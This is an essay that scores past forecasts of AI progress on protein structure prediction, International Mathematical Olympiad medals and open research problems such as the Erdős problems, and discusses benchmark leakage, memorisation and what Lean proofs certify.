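On the first day of the CASP14 conference, Moult said that "in some sense the problem is solved". Much of the argument that followed was about which problem he meant. AlQuraishi distinguished several, including predicting the shape of a single chain, the shape of a complex of several chains, the different shapes one protein can take, and the process by which it folds. He considered the first solved in a limited sense. Given a list of related sequences, AlphaFold 2 could predict the shape of an ordinary single chain to within 3 or 4 Å more than 90% of the time.

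The crystallographer John Helliwell was more reserved in *DeepMind and CASP14* (2020). He accepted that there had been a breakthrough in predicting folds, the overall path of the chain, but he wanted the precision of individual atoms assessed case by case because a protein's function depends on exactly where its atoms are. About a third of proteins also contain metals, and predicting where a metal or a drug would bind remained unsolved.

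The date of the milestone depends on how it is defined. If predicting the right fold is enough, the 2018 results already qualified for most targets, as Kryshtafovych and colleagues point out. If the standard is laboratory accuracy for most single chains, the date is 2020. A forecast of a method that works for every protein in its natural surroundings would still be unfulfilled. AlQuraishi avoided much of this ambiguity by naming a score, so the choice of definition doesn't affect how far his forecast missed.

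He also wrote that, with the core problem solved, complexes and most other extensions had become engineering problems, in which experts know what to do even if it takes a lot of work. This was a new prediction of a kind, but nobody can score it because he gave no dates. Later rounds have nevertheless tested the idea.

### Complexes and RNA after 2020

Predictions of protein complexes improved sharply at first. At CASP15 in 2022, groups correctly predicted the overall fold and contact surfaces of complexes 90% of the time, up from 31% in 2020, according to Proteopedia's *Theoretical models*. Most of the gain came from a version of AlphaFold 2 that DeepMind had adapted for complexes. Some single-chain predictions still failed badly. For one very large protein, the best prediction in the round scored only 24.

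Progress slowed in 2024. *CASP16 protein monomer structure prediction assessment* calls predicting the folds of single domains (parts of a protein that fold on their own) "nearly solved", since at least one group found the right fold for every target. *Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16* describes complexes as an "unsolved challenge" and reports that even the leading groups predicted only slightly more than half of them to high accuracy. High accuracy is a stricter standard than getting the fold and contact surfaces right, so this doesn't mean that accuracy fell from 90%.

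The organizers now see a plateau. Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2025) write in their overview of the 2024 round, *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology*, that early assessors asked whether predictions were of any use, while current ones ask how soon biologists can do without experiments. Biologists still need experiments for several kinds of molecule. CASP (2026) lists immune complexes, such as an antibody attached to its target, as a major failure of current methods. An antibody develops within one animal's lifetime, so it has no long evolutionary history with its target for a program to learn from.

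RNA structure prediction follows a similar pattern. Deep-learning methods usually do no better than older ones, and both fail badly when no similar structure is known. Prediction is also still weak for proteins with few known relatives. In 2020 AlQuraishi thought AlphaFold 2 hardly depended on the number of related sequences, which now looks too optimistic.

For CASP17, in 2026, the organizers looked for hard targets. They told laboratories that a protein is probably "not a CASP-grade challenge" if it can be modeled well by AlphaFold 3, DeepMind's 2024 successor to AlphaFold 2. Choosing harder targets keeps the test useful but makes average scores harder to compare with earlier rounds, because a method could improve and still score lower.

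The CASP17 conference opened in Rome at the end of November. Mao and Yang (2026) reported in *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*, an article for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, that a team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin had come first in several categories, including single proteins and immune complexes. The team's program runs several prediction engines and selects among their results. The supercomputer centre, which announced the result, gave rankings but no accuracy scores. A team can lead on immune complexes and still get most of them wrong, so the rankings don't show whether the plateau has ended.

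### Do newer models memorize how drugs bind?

AlphaFold 3 and similar programs, called co-folding models, predict the structure of a protein together with the other molecules attached to it. An important use is predicting a ligand's pose. A ligand is a small molecule, such as a drug, that binds to a protein, and its pose is its position and orientation in the binding site.

In *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods* (2026), Škrinjar, Eberhardt and colleagues tested four leading co-folding models on 2,600 protein–ligand structures. All the structures were released after the models' training cutoff, so the exact answers could not have leaked. The researchers still concluded that the models largely memorize poses from their training data. *Integrating Machine Learning into Free Energy Perturbation Workflows* (2025), which reviews this benchmark and a similar one, reports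 that success depends strongly on how much a test case resembles the training data. The models do better with ligands that appear in many known structures than with unfamiliar drug-like molecules.

Critics suspected that AlphaFold 2 was much less accurate on structures unlike its training data, but the CASP14 scores didn't show this, since accuracy on single proteins fell only slightly when there was no known relative. The pattern does appear in ligand prediction, where accuracy falls heavily when the binding pose is new. Researchers therefore need to check how similar each test case is to the training data, as well as when it was released.

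The models have probably learned something beyond stored poses. In *Assessing the potential of deep learning for protein–ligand docking* (2025), they generally outperformed older methods for fitting a ligand into a protein, though they too struggled with new poses. A model can also be more useful in practice than a poor pose score suggests. In retrospective tests, AlphaFold 2's protein structures gave less accurate ligand poses than laboratory structures. But when researchers searched for new ligands with each kind of structure, they found similar numbers of ligands, and the ligands were of similar quality, according to *Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes* (2026).

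A shortage of examples may explain much of the difference between proteins and ligands. In September 2026 Inc. Russia reported that the Protein Data Bank holds more than 200,000 structures, but perhaps only 10,000 of proteins bound to drug-like molecules. Five drug companies had therefore trained OpenFold3, an open counterpart of AlphaFold 3, on 20,167 confidential structures. The new version made highly accurate predictions for more than half of 1,056 test cases, compared with about a third for the original. Other researchers have not yet reviewed the work and cannot freely test the model. The model may have improved because it learned more about how ligands bind in general, or only because more of the test cases closely matched structures in its training data.

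## Olympiad mathematics

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is an annual contest for school students. More than 100 countries enter teams of up to six. Contestants work alone on six new problems over two days, with four and a half hours each day for three problems. They write proofs, and human experts mark each proof out of seven, so a perfect score is 42. A correct answer without a proof earns at most one point.

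The problems cover algebra, geometry, number theory and combinatorics (the mathematics of counting and arrangement). According to Epoch AI, a research institute that measures AI progress, problems 1 and 4 might be routine for good undergraduates, while problems 3 and 6 are sometimes very difficult even for professional mathematicians.

About 8% of contestants win gold, and the score they need changes from year to year. Four complete solutions were enough in three of the ten contests before 2025, and contestants needed five in the other seven. Gold is therefore a less stable target than a score on a static test set such as MATH, but the problems are new every year.

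### Christiano's 8% and Yudkowsky's 16%

In November 2021 Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who both study the risks of advanced AI, were debating how suddenly AI would improve. They looked for a near-term event they disagreed about and chose the IMO. Christiano gave an 8% chance that an AI built before the contest would win gold in any year from 2022 to 2025, and a 4% chance that one would solve the hardest problem. Yudkowsky gave at least a 16% chance of gold. Christiano published these forecasts in February 2022 in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* and later treated Yudkowsky's as exactly 16%.

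Christiano had competed at the IMO, and he at first thought an AI winning gold by 2025 was out of reach. He raised his estimate within a week, after looking up old problems and medal cutoffs. In a later comment on Manifold's play-money market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, he called his first reaction a classic case of overestimating the difficulty of tasks in one's own field. He also thought that wanting to stay consistent had kept his final estimate too low.

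He expected any gold medal to come from a traditional theorem prover, a program that searches for proofs in a formal language, in a year with suitable problems and a low cutoff. Such a program might solve the two easiest problems, geometry problems, and some kinds of inequalities and equations. He thought it very unlikely that a language model could solve hard combinatorics problems, which tend to need a new idea each time.

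Unlike the Go forecasters, neither man had a trend to extend. Christiano wrote that there was almost no trend and that few people had worked on theorem proving, so the result would be little evidence about trend extrapolation. He did think a gold medal would be significant evidence about AI in general, and that it might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to about 40%.

Other people's opinions varied widely. One reader gave 30%, sensing that the problem would be easier than most people thought. Another believed that most deep-learning researchers would give more than 16%, while Christiano guessed that most AI academics would agree with him. The superforecasters in a 2022 tournament were more doubtful than either man.

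### Prices before the 2025 contest

The Manifold market opened soon after Christiano's post. Its price is the traders' probability of gold by the end of 2025.

| Date | Price |
|---|---|
| Early 2022 | 58%, then 40% |
| July 2024, after DeepMind's silver-level result | 69% |
| About January 2025 | 81–85% |
| 25 May 2025 | 69% |
| 7 June 2025 | 58% |
| 12 July 2025 | 45% |
| After OpenAI's announcement on 19 July 2025 | 93% |

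The first prices are weak evidence. One trader, who pushed the price down from 58% to 40%, said the bet looked like a bargain but complained that it would tie up his money for years. Even so, the early prices were far above both men's estimates.

By January 2025, traders on Manifold were discussing o3, a new OpenAI model that reasons at length before it answers. Some doubted that it could write rigorous proofs, and one pointed out that a laboratory might exceed the time limit to get a better score. The price then fell. In May it was 69% in the list of related questions beside Manifold's *When would AI first get a gold medal or equivalent in IMO*, and two weeks later it was 58% in the Manifold list. Three days before the exam, traders thought a gold medal was slightly less likely than not.

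The doubts about proofs had some basis, since no model did well at first on the United States olympiad in March 2025. Christiano had also set strict terms for settling the exchange. The system had to produce one final proof per problem within the students' time limit, with no partial credit, and nobody could adjust the system after seeing the problems. Some of the fall may reflect those terms more than doubts about ability.

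Metaculus asked narrower questions. *When will an open-source AI win a Gold Medal* (2021) required a program that anyone could download. In October 2024 its median answer was July 2026, with half the probability between March 2025 and October 2028. *When will a publicly-available LLM achieve gold on the International Math Olympiad* had only 15 forecasters in March 2025, and their median was November 2025. By early July the median had moved to January 2026, according to the list beside another Metaculus question, *In what year will the XTX AI International Math Olympiad main prize* (2023).

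The systems that reached gold in July 2025 were private, so their results settled neither question. In August, the median Metaculus forecast for an open-source gold was still 15 August 2026, about a month after the next contest.

### Silver in 2024

In July 2024 Google DeepMind announced that two of its programs had together solved four of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. They scored 28 points, one below the gold cutoff.

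AlphaGeometry 2 solved problem 4, the geometry problem, and AlphaProof solved problems 1, 2 and 6. AlphaProof writes its proofs in Lean, a formal language that lets a computer check every step. People translated the problems into Lean first, but AlphaProof still had to find the answers. On problem 6, which asks for the smallest number with a certain property, it generated hundreds of guesses and ruled many out with counterexamples.

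Popular Science's *Human teens beat AI at an international math competition* reports that AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 needed two to three days of computing, while the students had nine hours. One more point would have earned a gold-medal score, but the result still would not have met Christiano's terms. He had never considered silver very surprising. In 2022 he put the chance of bronze or silver at perhaps 20%, though he had thought much less about that number.

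### Gold in 2025

On 19 July 2025, three days after the exam, OpenAI announced that an unreleased language model had solved five of the six problems. It scored 35, the gold cutoff. According to the company's account, reproduced in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* (Willison, 2025), the model read the official problems and wrote proofs in ordinary language, within the students' time limits and without internet or tools. OpenAI said three former IMO medalists graded each proof independently and then had to agree on the score.

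Google DeepMind solved the same five problems with a version of its Gemini model. The IMO's own graders marked its proofs, and Dawn quotes the contest's president, Gregor Dolinar, confirming the 35 points. He called the solutions "clear, precise and most of them easy to follow". Five students had perfect scores.

OpenAI chose its own graders, so its grading is weaker evidence than DeepMind's. But DeepMind's result alone establishes the milestone, and Christiano had said he would accept a company's grading if it looked defensible. He later confirmed that the market should pay out.

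Noam Brown of OpenAI, who had earlier built the poker program Libratus, said that the result surprised many researchers at the company. He also stressed that OpenAI had not built the model for the IMO. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* reproduces a statement by Alexander Wei, also of OpenAI, who estimated that top humans need about one minute for a problem from the MATH test set and about 100 minutes for an IMO problem.

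### Perfect scores in 2026

The 2026 contest took place in Shanghai in July. Seven of the 666 students scored 42, and two Chinese technology companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, announced their models had done the same. GMA News' *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top math contest* reports that companies received the problems after the students had finished and had to return solutions within a time limit. Xiaohongshu said it allowed no human intervention and submitted its solutions to the IMO organizers for grading.

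GMA News attributes both scores to the companies and quotes no confirmation from the organizers like the one Dolinar gave DeepMind in 2025. However, *Premieră mondială* (2026), an article in the Romanian newspaper Jurnalul, reports that the organizers graded both models. The claims are plausible and specific but less certain than the Google result.

The investor Deedy Das also reported scores of 42 for models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Axiom Math and Moonshot AI. He ran that test himself, and according to Jurnalul the graders were AI agents. *DeepSeek wins IMO Gold on 12 cents* (2026), by the coding-tool company Cline, shows that scores from such tests can differ. Cline gave the problems to eight models and had other models grade the proofs without knowing which model had written each one. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol again scored 42, but Moonshot's Kimi K3, which had scored 42 in Das's test, scored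 35, even though Cline kept each model's best of several attempts at each problem.

Cline's results are also relevant to the open-source question at Metaculus. The cutoff for gold in 2026 was 29 points, and four models that anyone can download scored at least 30. If those scores count, the Metaculus median was close to right. But none of the four would have reached the cutoff under the rule that Christiano applied, which gives no partial credit. Kimi K3 fully solved four problems, worth 28 points, and the other three models fully solved three each.

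### Scoring the exchange

An AI won gold in the last contest the forecasts covered, so Yudkowsky's forecast scored one bit better than Christiano's. If no AI had won gold by then, Christiano's would have scored about an eighth of a bit better.

$$\log_2\frac{0.16}{0.08} = 1, \qquad \log_2\frac{0.92}{0.84} \approx 0.13.$$

The two forecasts would have scored equally well on average if the real chance had been about 12%. If the chance was higher than that, 16% was the better forecast.

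| Forecaster | Date | Forecast | What happened | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | November 2021 | 16% chance of gold by the 2025 contest | Gold in 2025 | 2.64 bits |
| Paul Christiano | November 2021 | 8% chance of gold by the 2025 contest | Gold in 2025 | 3.64 bits |
| Paul Christiano | November 2021 | 4% chance of solving the hardest problem by then | Not solved | 0.06 bits |
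| Manifold traders | 12 July 2025 | 45% chance of gold by the end of 2025 | Gold in 2025 | 1.15 bits |
| Epoch AI | Before the 2025 contest | 5% chance that a language model solves problem 3 or 6, or shows real creativity | Two models solved problem 3 | 4.32 bits |

Yudkowsky won the exchange, but he too thought gold unlikely. A forecaster who said 50% would have beaten him by more than 1.5 bits. One bit is a small reward for being right about a single question, as Christiano said at the time. Christiano first wrote that a win should double the weight people gave Yudkowsky's opinion relative to his own, then withdrew the suggestion because neither of them had thought carefully about the IMO.

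In his comment before the 2025 contest, when no system had yet won gold, Christiano said that public progress in mathematics over the previous four years had been near the 90th percentile of what he expected. By that account, he had seen only about a one-in-ten chance of progress at least that fast.

### Did the hardest-problem forecast hold?

Christiano fixed a rule for which problem would count as the hardest, to avoid arguing about it afterwards. It would be problem 6 unless that was geometry, or was algebra while problem 3 was combinatorics. In those cases it would be problem 3. He distrusted geometry and algebra problems as tests because a machine might solve them by routine methods that people find too laborious.

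In 2024, problem 3 was combinatorics and problem 6 was algebra, so problem 3 counted as the hardest under the rule. AlphaProof failed to solve it. In 2025, problem 3 was number theory and problem 6 was combinatorics, so problem 6 counted as the hardest. Neither OpenAI nor Google DeepMind solved it. No system was known to have solved the hardest problem in 2022 or 2023 either, so the outcome forecast at 4% did not happen.

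The forecast nearly failed in 2024, when AlphaProof solved problem 6, which almost no student managed. If the rule had named problem 6, the forecast would have held only because AlphaProof needed days. Christiano had said he would rather pick the hardest problem after seeing the test, and a judge looking at the students' scores could well have picked problem 6.

But the way AlphaProof solved it supports his rule. The problem concerns functions that satisfy a certain equation, and humans solve it by proving general facts about such functions and building on them. According to Epoch AI, AlphaProof applied the equation repeatedly until it had covered every case, producing a long, tedious proof. The organizers' guide for graders contains seven solutions, and none resembles AlphaProof's. AlphaProof's approach was the kind of shortcut that Christiano had tried to exclude.

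The forecast held, but a 4% chance with a deadline one year later, in 2026, would probably have been a serious miss. Huawei and Xiaohongshu say their models scored 42 that year, a perfect score that requires solving every problem, including the hardest.

### Problems that yield to routine work

The case that this test was easy starts with geometry. Coordinates can turn a problem about lines and circles into equations, and a computer can work through equations that would take a student far too long. A reader of Christiano's post who had served on the jury of another hard olympiad wrote in 2022 that a program could very likely already solve most IMO geometry problems. The main difficulty was turning the text into algebra.

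Later results are consistent with his view. By April 2024, a combination of an older algebraic method and DeepMind's first AlphaGeometry had solved 27 of 30 past IMO geometry problems, while the average gold medalist would have solved 25.9. TongGeometry, a Chinese system described in Peking University's *Chinese AI goes next level in geometry* (2026), also invents problems. Its developers say three of these problems appeared in 2024 in a Chinese team qualifying exam and a leading US olympiad.

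Some inequalities are vulnerable too. Suppose a contestant has to prove that $a^2+b^2+c^2$ is never smaller than $ab+bc+ca$. A program can look for a way to write the difference as a sum of squares:

$$a^2+b^2+c^2-ab-bc-ca = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(a-b)^2+(b-c)^2+(c-a)^2\right].$$

A square is never negative, so the proof is finished. Another reader noted that a suitable program could use this method to solve problem 3 from the 2005 IMO in one line. The committee chooses problems that are hard for students, who have only a few hours and no computer.

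Combined with a moving cutoff, these weaknesses could produce a gold without much general ability. The former juror pointed to the 2015 contest, where the five easiest problems were two geometry problems, an easy combinatorics problem, and two equations of types that suit a machine. A specialized program might have scored 35 that year without being able to attempt the remaining problem. In 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind scored 35, missing only the sixth problem.

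The forecast also allowed four attempts. Christiano later estimated that the skills he expected of a theorem prover would win gold in 10–20% of years. If the difficulty of each contest is independent, a program with those skills that entered all four would win at least once with a probability between

$$1-0.9^4 \approx 34\% \qquad \text{and} \qquad 1-0.8^4 \approx 59\%.$$

In practice the repeated chances helped less than this, because no system came close to gold until the third contest.

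The easy-benchmark explanation does not fit Christiano's forecast, because he had already taken the shortcuts into account when he gave gold an 8% chance. He listed geometry, inequalities and lucky years among the main ways an AI could win, and they are the reason he considered gold twice as likely as an AI solving the hardest problem.

The 2025 gold also came by a different route from the one he had in mind. The winning systems were language models writing ordinary proofs, not traditional theorem provers. The gold cutoff was 35 points rather than 28, and only one of the five problems they solved was plain geometry.

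### Was 2025 an easy year?

Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) makes a different objection, that the problems set in 2025 made the contest badly suited to measuring progress. It relies on difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the US team, in which 25 is a medium problem, 40 is hard and 50 is "brutal".

| 2025 problem | Subject | Chen's rating | Solved by OpenAI and Google DeepMind |
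|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Combinatorics and geometry | 5 | Yes |
| 2 | Geometry | 20 | Yes |
| 3 | Number theory | 25 | Yes |
| 4 | Number theory | 15 | Yes |
| 5 | Algebra | 15 | Yes |
| 6 | Combinatorics | 50 | No |

The 2025 IMO had only one hard problem instead of the usual two. Only one other year since 2000 had at least five problems rated 25 or lower for difficulty. Google had announced in May 2025 that Gemini's Deep Think mode had solved a problem rated 30 from the US olympiad, and AlphaProof had solved one rated 40 in 2024. The five easier problems on the 2025 IMO were therefore rated no harder than problems AI systems had already solved.

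Epoch AI also read the proofs and found little that looked new. Problem 3 concerns functions that obey a divisibility condition for every pair of positive whole numbers. Trying particular values, especially primes, is the natural first step and leads almost directly to the solution. The language models took the same approach as people. They were clumsier on problem 1, where they needed paragraphs of algebra to show that removing one line from a triangular arrangement leaves a smaller arrangement of the same kind. A student can see this without the algebra, and Chen's solution covers it in a sentence.

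No language model found the right answer to Problem 6, let alone proved it. The problem asks for the smallest number of rectangular tiles that can cover a grid of 2025 by 2025 squares while leaving exactly one square uncovered in each row and column. An obvious arrangement uses 4,048 tiles, and the best uses 2,112.

This is good evidence that the companies were lucky with the difficulty of the problems that year. Both scored exactly the cutoff, so they might well have missed the medal if problem 3 had been harder. DeepMind was unlucky in 2024, when its four solutions earned 28 points, one short of the cutoff. The same score would have met the cutoff in three of the previous ten years.

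The unusual problems also affected Epoch AI's own forecast. Before the contest, it gave a 5% chance that a language model would either show real creativity or solve problem 3 or 6. Two models solved problem 3, so the forecast missed. But Epoch AI had chosen problem 3 because it is normally hard, and in 2025 it was not. Forecasters who use a problem's position to predict ability have to allow for how much the difficulty at that position can vary.

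None of this does much to defend the 2021 forecasts. Epoch AI finds little change between May and July 2025, but Christiano made his forecast when AI systems failed nearly all of the much easier MATH problems. If AI could already solve medium olympiad problems by May 2025, the surprise came before the medal, as most of the surprise in Go came before the match with Lee Sedol.

Epoch AI also acknowledges that the gold showed something new about reliability. The systems had one submission per problem, and all five proofs were complete. Models already available to the public were far less reliable. *MathArena* (2025), which tests models on newly released competitions, reports that they scored below 40% on the 2025 IMO. In the best of its four runs, Gemini 2.5 Pro, the top scorer among them, fully solved only problem 3. In each run, it wrote 32 solutions to the problem and judged them against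 one another.

### Evidence from other new contests

If the 2025 gold had depended on easy problems, the next difficult set should have stopped the same kind of system. The closest test is the 2026 IMO, where the median student scored zero on both problem 3 and problem 6, according to Cline. The language models of 2025 had failed completely on that year's hard problem. In 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol scored full marks on problems 3 and 6, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 lost one point on problem 3. Even allowing for model graders and repeated attempts, these results are hard to attribute to a lucky set of questions.

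Two contests held in between support the same conclusion. In September 2025 OpenAI entered the world finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest, in which teams of university students have five hours to write programs that solve 12 new problems. OpenAI's system solved all 12, and the best student team solved 11. The organizers run each submitted program on hidden test cases, so the result did not depend on anyone's opinion of a proof. The rules allow repeated submissions, with a time penalty for wrong ones. OpenAI says its system solved 11 problems on the first attempt and the hardest on the ninth.

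The Putnam is a 12-problem mathematics competition for undergraduates in the United States and Canada. Researchers in Grace's 2016 survey expected AI to need decades to match its best contestants. After the December 2025 exam, Axiom Math reported that its theorem prover had solved all 12 problems, although it finished some after the students' time limit. The prover wrote its solutions in Lean, which removes most doubt about the grading.

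The programming final and the Putnam are better evidence about the systems than about the forecasts, because nobody in the exchange gave a probability for either one. They also came after the IMO gold, when companies had a strong incentive to enter contests they expected to win and to say little about those that went badly. Epoch AI had raised the same worry about AlphaProof, having heard almost nothing about it in the year after its silver. But the two contests differ enough from the IMO that a quirk of olympiad geometry or one easy set of problems cannot account for all the results.

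### New problems in familiar styles

A new contest rules out leaked answers only for systems built before it, so the protection is short-lived. Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, said in Epoch AI's *AI math capabilities could be jagged for a long time* that basically every frontier model had won gold on the last IMO. A gold medal from a model trained after the contest is weaker evidence than the original results, and Christiano refused to count a system built after the contest it attempted.

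Even on the first day, a new problem can resemble an old one. Olympiads have existed for decades, many countries publish their problems with solutions, and a language model can learn from far more of them than a student can read. Willison reports that Google also gave its 2025 system access to a selected collection of good solutions to mathematics problems and included general tips on the IMO in its instructions.

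Students prepare in much the same way, so this was not cheating, and a forecast of gold did not exclude it. But it affects what the score means, because a program that recognizes the right technique from a thousand similar problems may do much worse on an unfamiliar type of problem. The 2025 results fit that description fairly well, since the models solved the five problems with natural starting points and made no progress on the one that needed an original construction.

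Models' training may also cover more mathematics than the committee expects a student to know. One problem in the 2025 US olympiad was related to Gabriel graphs, a geometry topic that few contestants would have encountered. According to Epoch AI, several models identified the connection, but it did not help them enough to solve the problem.

Olympiad problems have no measure of similarity like the one the protein-prediction assessors used. Two problems can look unrelated but depend on the same trick, and a small change in wording can make a familiar method useless. The perfect scores of 2026 make it less likely that the systems were just matching old solutions, because the hardest IMO problems are the most likely to need something new. They don't rule it out, because the committee chooses problems that it already knows how to solve and that a student can solve in an afternoon with school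 mathematics.

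## Open problems in research mathematics

Unlike olympiad problems, open problems have no known solution, and some have remained unsolved for a century. If nobody has written down a solution, a program cannot have seen one in training, so open problems should be the hardest case for the easy-benchmark explanation. Proposed solutions are also the hardest to judge because there is no answer key. Someone has to check the proof, confirm that it proves the right statement, and make sure that nobody had proved it before.

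### The forecasts

In her 2016 survey of AI researchers, Katja Grace asked when AI would routinely choose and prove theorems good enough for top mathematics journals. The median answer was about 43 years, or roughly 2059. By the 2023 edition, it had fallen to 22 years, or 2045. The 2023 median for AI solving a long-standing mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize Problem, was 27 years, or 2050. The Clay Mathematics Institute named seven Millennium Prize Problems in 2000 and offered $1 million for each. By the start of 2026, mathematicians had solved only one, the Poincaré conjecture.

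Other expectations were too vague to score. Epoch AI wrote in *FrontierMath*, an introduction to an earlier collection of unsolved problems, that AI would likely "soon" solve problems that no human had solved. In September 2026 OpenAI tried an unreleased model on all six remaining Millennium problems. "We didn't expect it to solve any," Noam Brown said, according to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026). He said this after the company had announced a solution, and he gave no probability.

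### Problems that only looked open

In October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5, then the company's newest language model, had solved ten Erdős problems, which are among the many hundreds of questions posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. The mathematician Thomas Bloom, who has catalogued the problems on a website since 2023, replied that "open" on his site meant only that he knew of no solution. GPT-5 had searched the literature and found papers that already solved the problems, and the executive deleted his announcement.

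This was a clear case of leakage because the answers were already in print. Finding a forgotten paper is useful to mathematicians, but it is a different ability from proving something new. A forecaster who had counted the announcement as a milestone would have been measuring the ability to search the literature.

A milder version of the problem appeared in August 2026, when OpenAI published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, which it described as a selection of its results. The company initially said that there had been no progress on the main result of these problems for at least a decade. Scientific American reports that, according to experts, two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. The results could still be new, since mathematicians build on one another's ideas, but the problems were closer to a solution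 than OpenAI had claimed.

Many open problems are also open because few people have tried them. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, write that many of the Erdős problems solved by AI were obscure until the Erdős Problems website popularised them, and needed only straightforward changes to well-known techniques. With hundreds of such problems, a program that tries them all will probably find some easy ones.

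Not every problem AI has solved was obscure. In May 2026 OpenAI announced a counterexample to Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture, about how many pairs among a given number of points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) describes the conjecture as simple to explain and mathematically deep. Mathematicians had written many papers about it, and Bloom, who had criticised the use of his website as a measure of AI progress, considered its solution a watershed.

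### What a Lean proof certifies

Checking a long proof can take experts months, so AI companies increasingly publish proofs in Lean, the formal language that AlphaProof used at the 2024 olympiad. Leonardo de Moura developed the first version at Microsoft in 2013 to prove computer code correct, according to the blog Computational Complexity (2026). A small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the axioms. If the kernel accepts a proof, the theorem is almost certainly true as written, whether a person or an AI wrote the proof.

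The kernel cannot tell whether the theorem is the one that mathematicians had in mind. The Erdős–Straus conjecture, for example, concerns every whole number $n$ greater than 2. It states that there are three different positive whole numbers $x$, $y$ and $z$ with

$$\frac{4}{n} = \frac{1}{x}+\frac{1}{y}+\frac{1}{z}.$$

When Lean divides one whole number by another, it drops the remainder, so 4/7, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 all become 0. If someone stating the Erdős–Straus conjecture forgets to tell Lean to use fractions, the false equation $4/7 = 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4$ becomes $0 = 0 + 0 + 0$, which is true. A program could then "prove" the conjecture in a few lines.

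Even a careful translation can leave room for argument. Adamczewski and Bloom describe an earlier test in which another group ran a proof-search agent on 353 formal statements of Erdős problems and their variants, and the agent settled nine. One of those problems depended on the meaning of "density". The agent disproved it under one reading and proved it under another, while a third reading remained open. The nine statements covered seven problems, and the agent unambiguously solved four of them.

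Lean also doesn't check whether a result is new, important or enlightening, so it would have accepted formal versions of the ten old solutions that GPT-5 found.

### Sixty-eight problems chosen in advance

Developers choose which problems to try and which successes to announce. Adamczewski and Bloom quote the mathematician Terence Tao: "Successes are announced and failures are not." Without the failures, nobody can calculate how often a system succeeds.

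Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduced a set of problems meant to fix this. Before the test began, Bloom picked 68 problems he considered among the hardest and most interesting of the 652 Erdős problems still open. A model had one attempt to prove or disprove each problem in Lean, and the attempt ended after $300 of computing or 72 hours of work.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. Astra's runs cost almost twice the intended amount, because OpenAI had not published Astra's prices and the researchers had used those of an older model. They corrected for this by discarding a third solution, which had cost $405.

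Epoch AI then gave Astra more attempts, often with larger budgets. Across all attempts, Astra solved five problems, at a total cost of more than $220,000.

| Erdős problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
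| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |
| 56 others | Unsolved | 0 of 172 | None |

Astra solved two of the problems on every attempt and failed all 172 attempts on the other 56, so the choice of problem mattered much more than luck on any one attempt. Astra may still be able to solve a few of the 56, because even if it had a 50% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, it would fail three times in a row one time in eight.

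Problem 1 dates from 1931, and Erdős called it "perhaps my first serious problem". It asks for sets of whole numbers in which no two different selections have the same sum. The powers of two work: 1, 2, 4 and 8 give a different total for every selection. But 3, 5, 6 and 7 also work, and their largest number is smaller. Erdős conjectured that such savings have a limit, so that for some fixed positive $c$, the largest number $N$ in a set of $n$ numbers always satisfies

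$$N \geq c \cdot 2^n.$$

The best human construction had reached about $0.22 \cdot 2^n$. Astra proved that sets exist with $N$ below any fixed fraction of $2^n$, so no such $c$ exists.

The models are unlikely to have memorised these solutions. Nobody knew of a solution to any of the 68 problems in August 2026, and the models' training data ended earlier. Bloom's first reading also suggests that Astra's six disproofs of problem 74 contain three distinct arguments, whereas a model reciting one solution would presumably repeat it. Astra could still have combined known techniques, since it had an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers. Bloom warns that even a famous problem may be solved by a small change to an existing method that everyone had missed.

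A model scored nothing for a correct argument unless it could also write the argument in Lean, which may require proving standard results that Lean's library lacks. OpenAI's proof about unit distances took 18 pages in ordinary language and 1.2 million lines in Lean. The weakest point is the translation of the problems into Lean. Contributors to a Google DeepMind library had already written 50 of the formal statements, and AI wrote the other 18. Bloom reviewed those 18, but Epoch AI acknowledged that errors might remain and was looking for further expert review.

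The 3% score soon understated what AI could do. According to Epoch AI's tracking page, *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October, many of them through a large release by OpenAI. Bloom had fixed the list in August, so OpenAI could not raise this figure by leaving out problems its model had failed to solve.

### Navier–Stokes

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. For a fluid of constant density, they are

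$$\partial_t u + (u\cdot\nabla)u = \nu\Delta u - \nabla p + f, \qquad \nabla\cdot u = 0,$$

where $u$ is the fluid's velocity, $p$ its pressure, $\nu$ its viscosity and $f$ a force from outside. The Millennium problem is whether a flow that starts smoothly can reach unlimited speed in a finite time. The Clay Institute accepts a proof of any one of four statements. Two say that smooth flows with no outside force always stay smooth, and the other two say that a flow can break down under a smooth force.

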